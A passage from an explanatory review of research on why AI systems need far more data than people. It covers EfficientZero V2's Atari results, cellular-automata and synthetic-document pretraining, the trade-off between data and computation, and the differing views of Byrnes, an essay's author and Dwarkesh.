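Each game lasted 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, the program's mean score across the 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the person in 15 of them.

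| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The mean overstates the program's performance, because Breakout and Demon Attack contribute about 40% of the total. By the essay's count, there were nine games in which the person beat every program that Wang and colleagues compared. These games mostly require long plans, patient timing or exploring a maze systematically. Imagined practice helps little if the program has never found a reward to aim for, whereas a person can guess the goal.

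Even so, this is the best evidence that a different algorithm can greatly reduce the need for data. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares the first version of EfficientZero with DQN, an older model-free program. EfficientZero had a mean score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16, while DQN had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 after 500 times as much play. Size doesn't seem to explain the later improvement either, since EfficientZero V2 scored higher than BBF, a strong rival, with fewer parameters.

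Practice inside a model can even replace real practice. The essay describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside that model, never in the real game, and was able to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps.

#### Does this apply to language and driving?

The saving doesn't carry over directly to learning a language from text. A language model already learns to predict what comes next, so in a sense pretraining gives it a world model of text. Imagined practice would help more with skills that involve acting and seeing the results. According to the essay, developers mostly train language models in these skills with model-free methods. One reader replied that for programming tasks, the real environment often takes fewer resources to run than a learned copy and is more accurate.

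The gap in driving is harder to explain by the lack of a world model. The essay reports that Waymo and Tesla both train their systems inside learned simulators, but these systems still need far more driving than a teenager does. It suggests that size is the main obstacle. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, thousands of times fewer than a brain's synapses. The size explanation is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by training a brain-sized driving network on the same data.

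### Getting more out of text

For language, researchers have instead tried to prepare a model better or to get more out of each document. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began training on data from cellular automata, which contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to their neighbours' states. The experiments used a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell had one of ten states. Every sequence followed a new, randomly generated rule, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

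The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. Models that started directly on text needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, even when the pattern tokens are counted. The pattern-trained models' final perplexity was 4–6% lower in most tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so their loss was about 0.04 to 0.06 lower. The patterns also worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

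Reasoning improved modestly. On a test of school mathematics, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. This suggests that training on the patterns taught the models to look for rules in the preceding text. It also supports the idea that a child's years of seeing and handling things could make language easier to learn, though a 1.6-fold saving is tiny compared with the gap.

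Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to use the connections between documents, which ordinary pretraining mostly ignores. They found pairs of related documents in the training data and trained a model to write the second after reading the first. This model wrote billions of tokens of new documents, which they added to the original text. For instance, it produced an essay on espresso machines from a forum post about coffee shops in San Diego.

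In the smaller experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens in total. With 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times, it averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion generated tokens raised this average by 2.3 points. Using 200 billion tokens of real text without repeats raised it by 5.5 points, so the generated documents gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion tokens of real text, generated documents gave 48% of the benefit of having about ten times as much.

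If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, these gains are equal to those from training on about 3.5 and 3 times as much real text. But about 15% of the generated documents contained factual errors in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from generating extra text to a weakness of the transformer. They argue that a network with better built-in assumptions might connect two related documents after reading each separately, just as it might infer "B is A" from "A is B". If they are right, the extra text partly makes up for a poor algorithm.

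Developers already use simpler kinds of synthetic text widely. *WRAP++* (2026) notes that the public dataset Nemotron-CC contains about 2 trillion synthetic tokens, and that 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic. The token counts of recent models therefore include some text that other models wrote, and developers may already have made part of the possible saving.

### Saving data is not the same as saving computation

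A method is data-efficient if it needs little data and compute-efficient if it needs little computation. A student who reads one textbook ten times needs fewer books than one who reads ten different textbooks once, but spends as many hours reading. Most of the methods above similarly reduce the data needed but not the computation.

| Method | Data saved | Effect on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata first (Lee and colleagues) | 1.3–1.6 times fewer tokens | Less overall, because training reaches the same loss sooner |
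| Generated documents (Yang and colleagues) | Worth roughly 3–3.5 times as much real text | More, to train the model that writes them and to generate 75–125 billion tokens |
| Inherited wiring (Kotar and Tuckute) | 40 times less text for the last generation | Much more, with about 42,000 updates before the last generation's 2,000 |
| EfficientZero compared with DQN | 500 times less play | More for each real step, because of search and repeated training on old games |

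Yang and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, but this doesn't count the computation used to produce the new documents. Their method starts with an ordinary pretrained model. If that model trains for as long as the final one, the whole process takes more than twice as much computation as training the final model alone.

The cellular automata are an exception. In the largest run, the patterns added less than 0.2% to the number of tokens, and the model then learned faster. The essay accepts that such gains exist, but argues that they will become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones, and that most further data savings will then require extra computation. That is plausible for known methods, but they can't show how much computation an undiscovered one would need.

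### Has anyone found a better learning rule?

Neural networks are trained with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how it would change with each parameter. According to the essay, the brain almost certainly learns in some other way, since backpropagation needs precisely coordinated signals that neurons don't seem to send. But the brain's learning rule isn't necessarily better. Gwern points out that researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and that all perform worse than backpropagation or at best about as well.

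Gwern also doubts that human brains have a uniquely good design. People are genetically very similar to other primates, and the human brain looks like a larger primate brain. Different kinds of artificial network have similar scaling exponents, which would be odd if some designs were fundamentally much better than others.

These reasons for doubt aren't decisive. All primates might share an excellent learning algorithm, and a comparison between humans and chimpanzees wouldn't reveal it. The networks with similar exponents all learn by backpropagation, so they provide little evidence about learners that don't. Because text has been plentiful, developers have had more reason to look for ways to save computation than ways to save data.

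### Where Byrnes, the essay and Dwarkesh disagree

Byrnes believes that the brain uses a much better algorithm than any that researchers have found. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that AI at human level and speed would need only something like "one consumer gaming GPU", even to train from scratch. This claim is about computation, and he says it rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and less on sample efficiency.

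*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, sensory data and the small size of models. The author expects better world models, replay of past experience and continual learning to close most of the remaining gap, but to use more computation. The author estimates that training an AI as capable as a person would take at least a thousand times more computing power than today's best gaming GPU has.

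Byrnes and the essay's author both think language models lack a good form of model-based reinforcement learning. The essay's author expects it to resemble existing algorithms, whereas Byrnes expects something that nobody has yet discovered.

The essay and Byrnes also count practice differently. The essay treats EfficientZero V2 as highly sample-efficient because it needs only two hours of real play. Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count too when the comparison is with people. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing tens of millions of games against itself, and he would still want to count them all even if nearly all had been imagined. Someone who plays chess in their head is paying little attention to anything else, so for people imagined practice takes time away from real experience.

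An engineer who is short of real data can ignore this objection, but it matters for explaining the brain. If human replay is as fast as a rat's, it could increase a person's exposure to language by at most about tenfold. EfficientZero V2 trains on each real step about 250 times. On those figures, the brain uses much less rehearsal, which supports Byrnes. One reader suggested that people might also run much faster simulations unconsciously. Byrnes finds this implausible, and no direct measurement settles the question.

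Dwarkesh's disagreement with the essay is about learners that are already educated. He argues that even if evolution accounted for everything a model learns in pretraining, that wouldn't explain why a pretrained model needs so many expert examples for each new skill. He adds that people can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

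He also estimates that self-driving systems need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years. The ratio depends on the company. Sixteen years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours. According to the essay, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,700 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, which would take only 74 times as long, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither total is the minimum a system needs, since the companies collect data for as long as it is useful.

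The same problem affects the argument about expert examples. Companies buy them to make a model reliable at tasks that customers will pay for, so their spending doesn't show how few examples would be enough. The essay can cite in-context learning as evidence that a pretrained model sometimes needs only one example, but the model doesn't retain what it learns that way once the prompt is gone. A fair test would teach the same unfamiliar skill to an educated adult and a pretrained model, using the same examples, and check what each could still do a month later without seeing the examples again.
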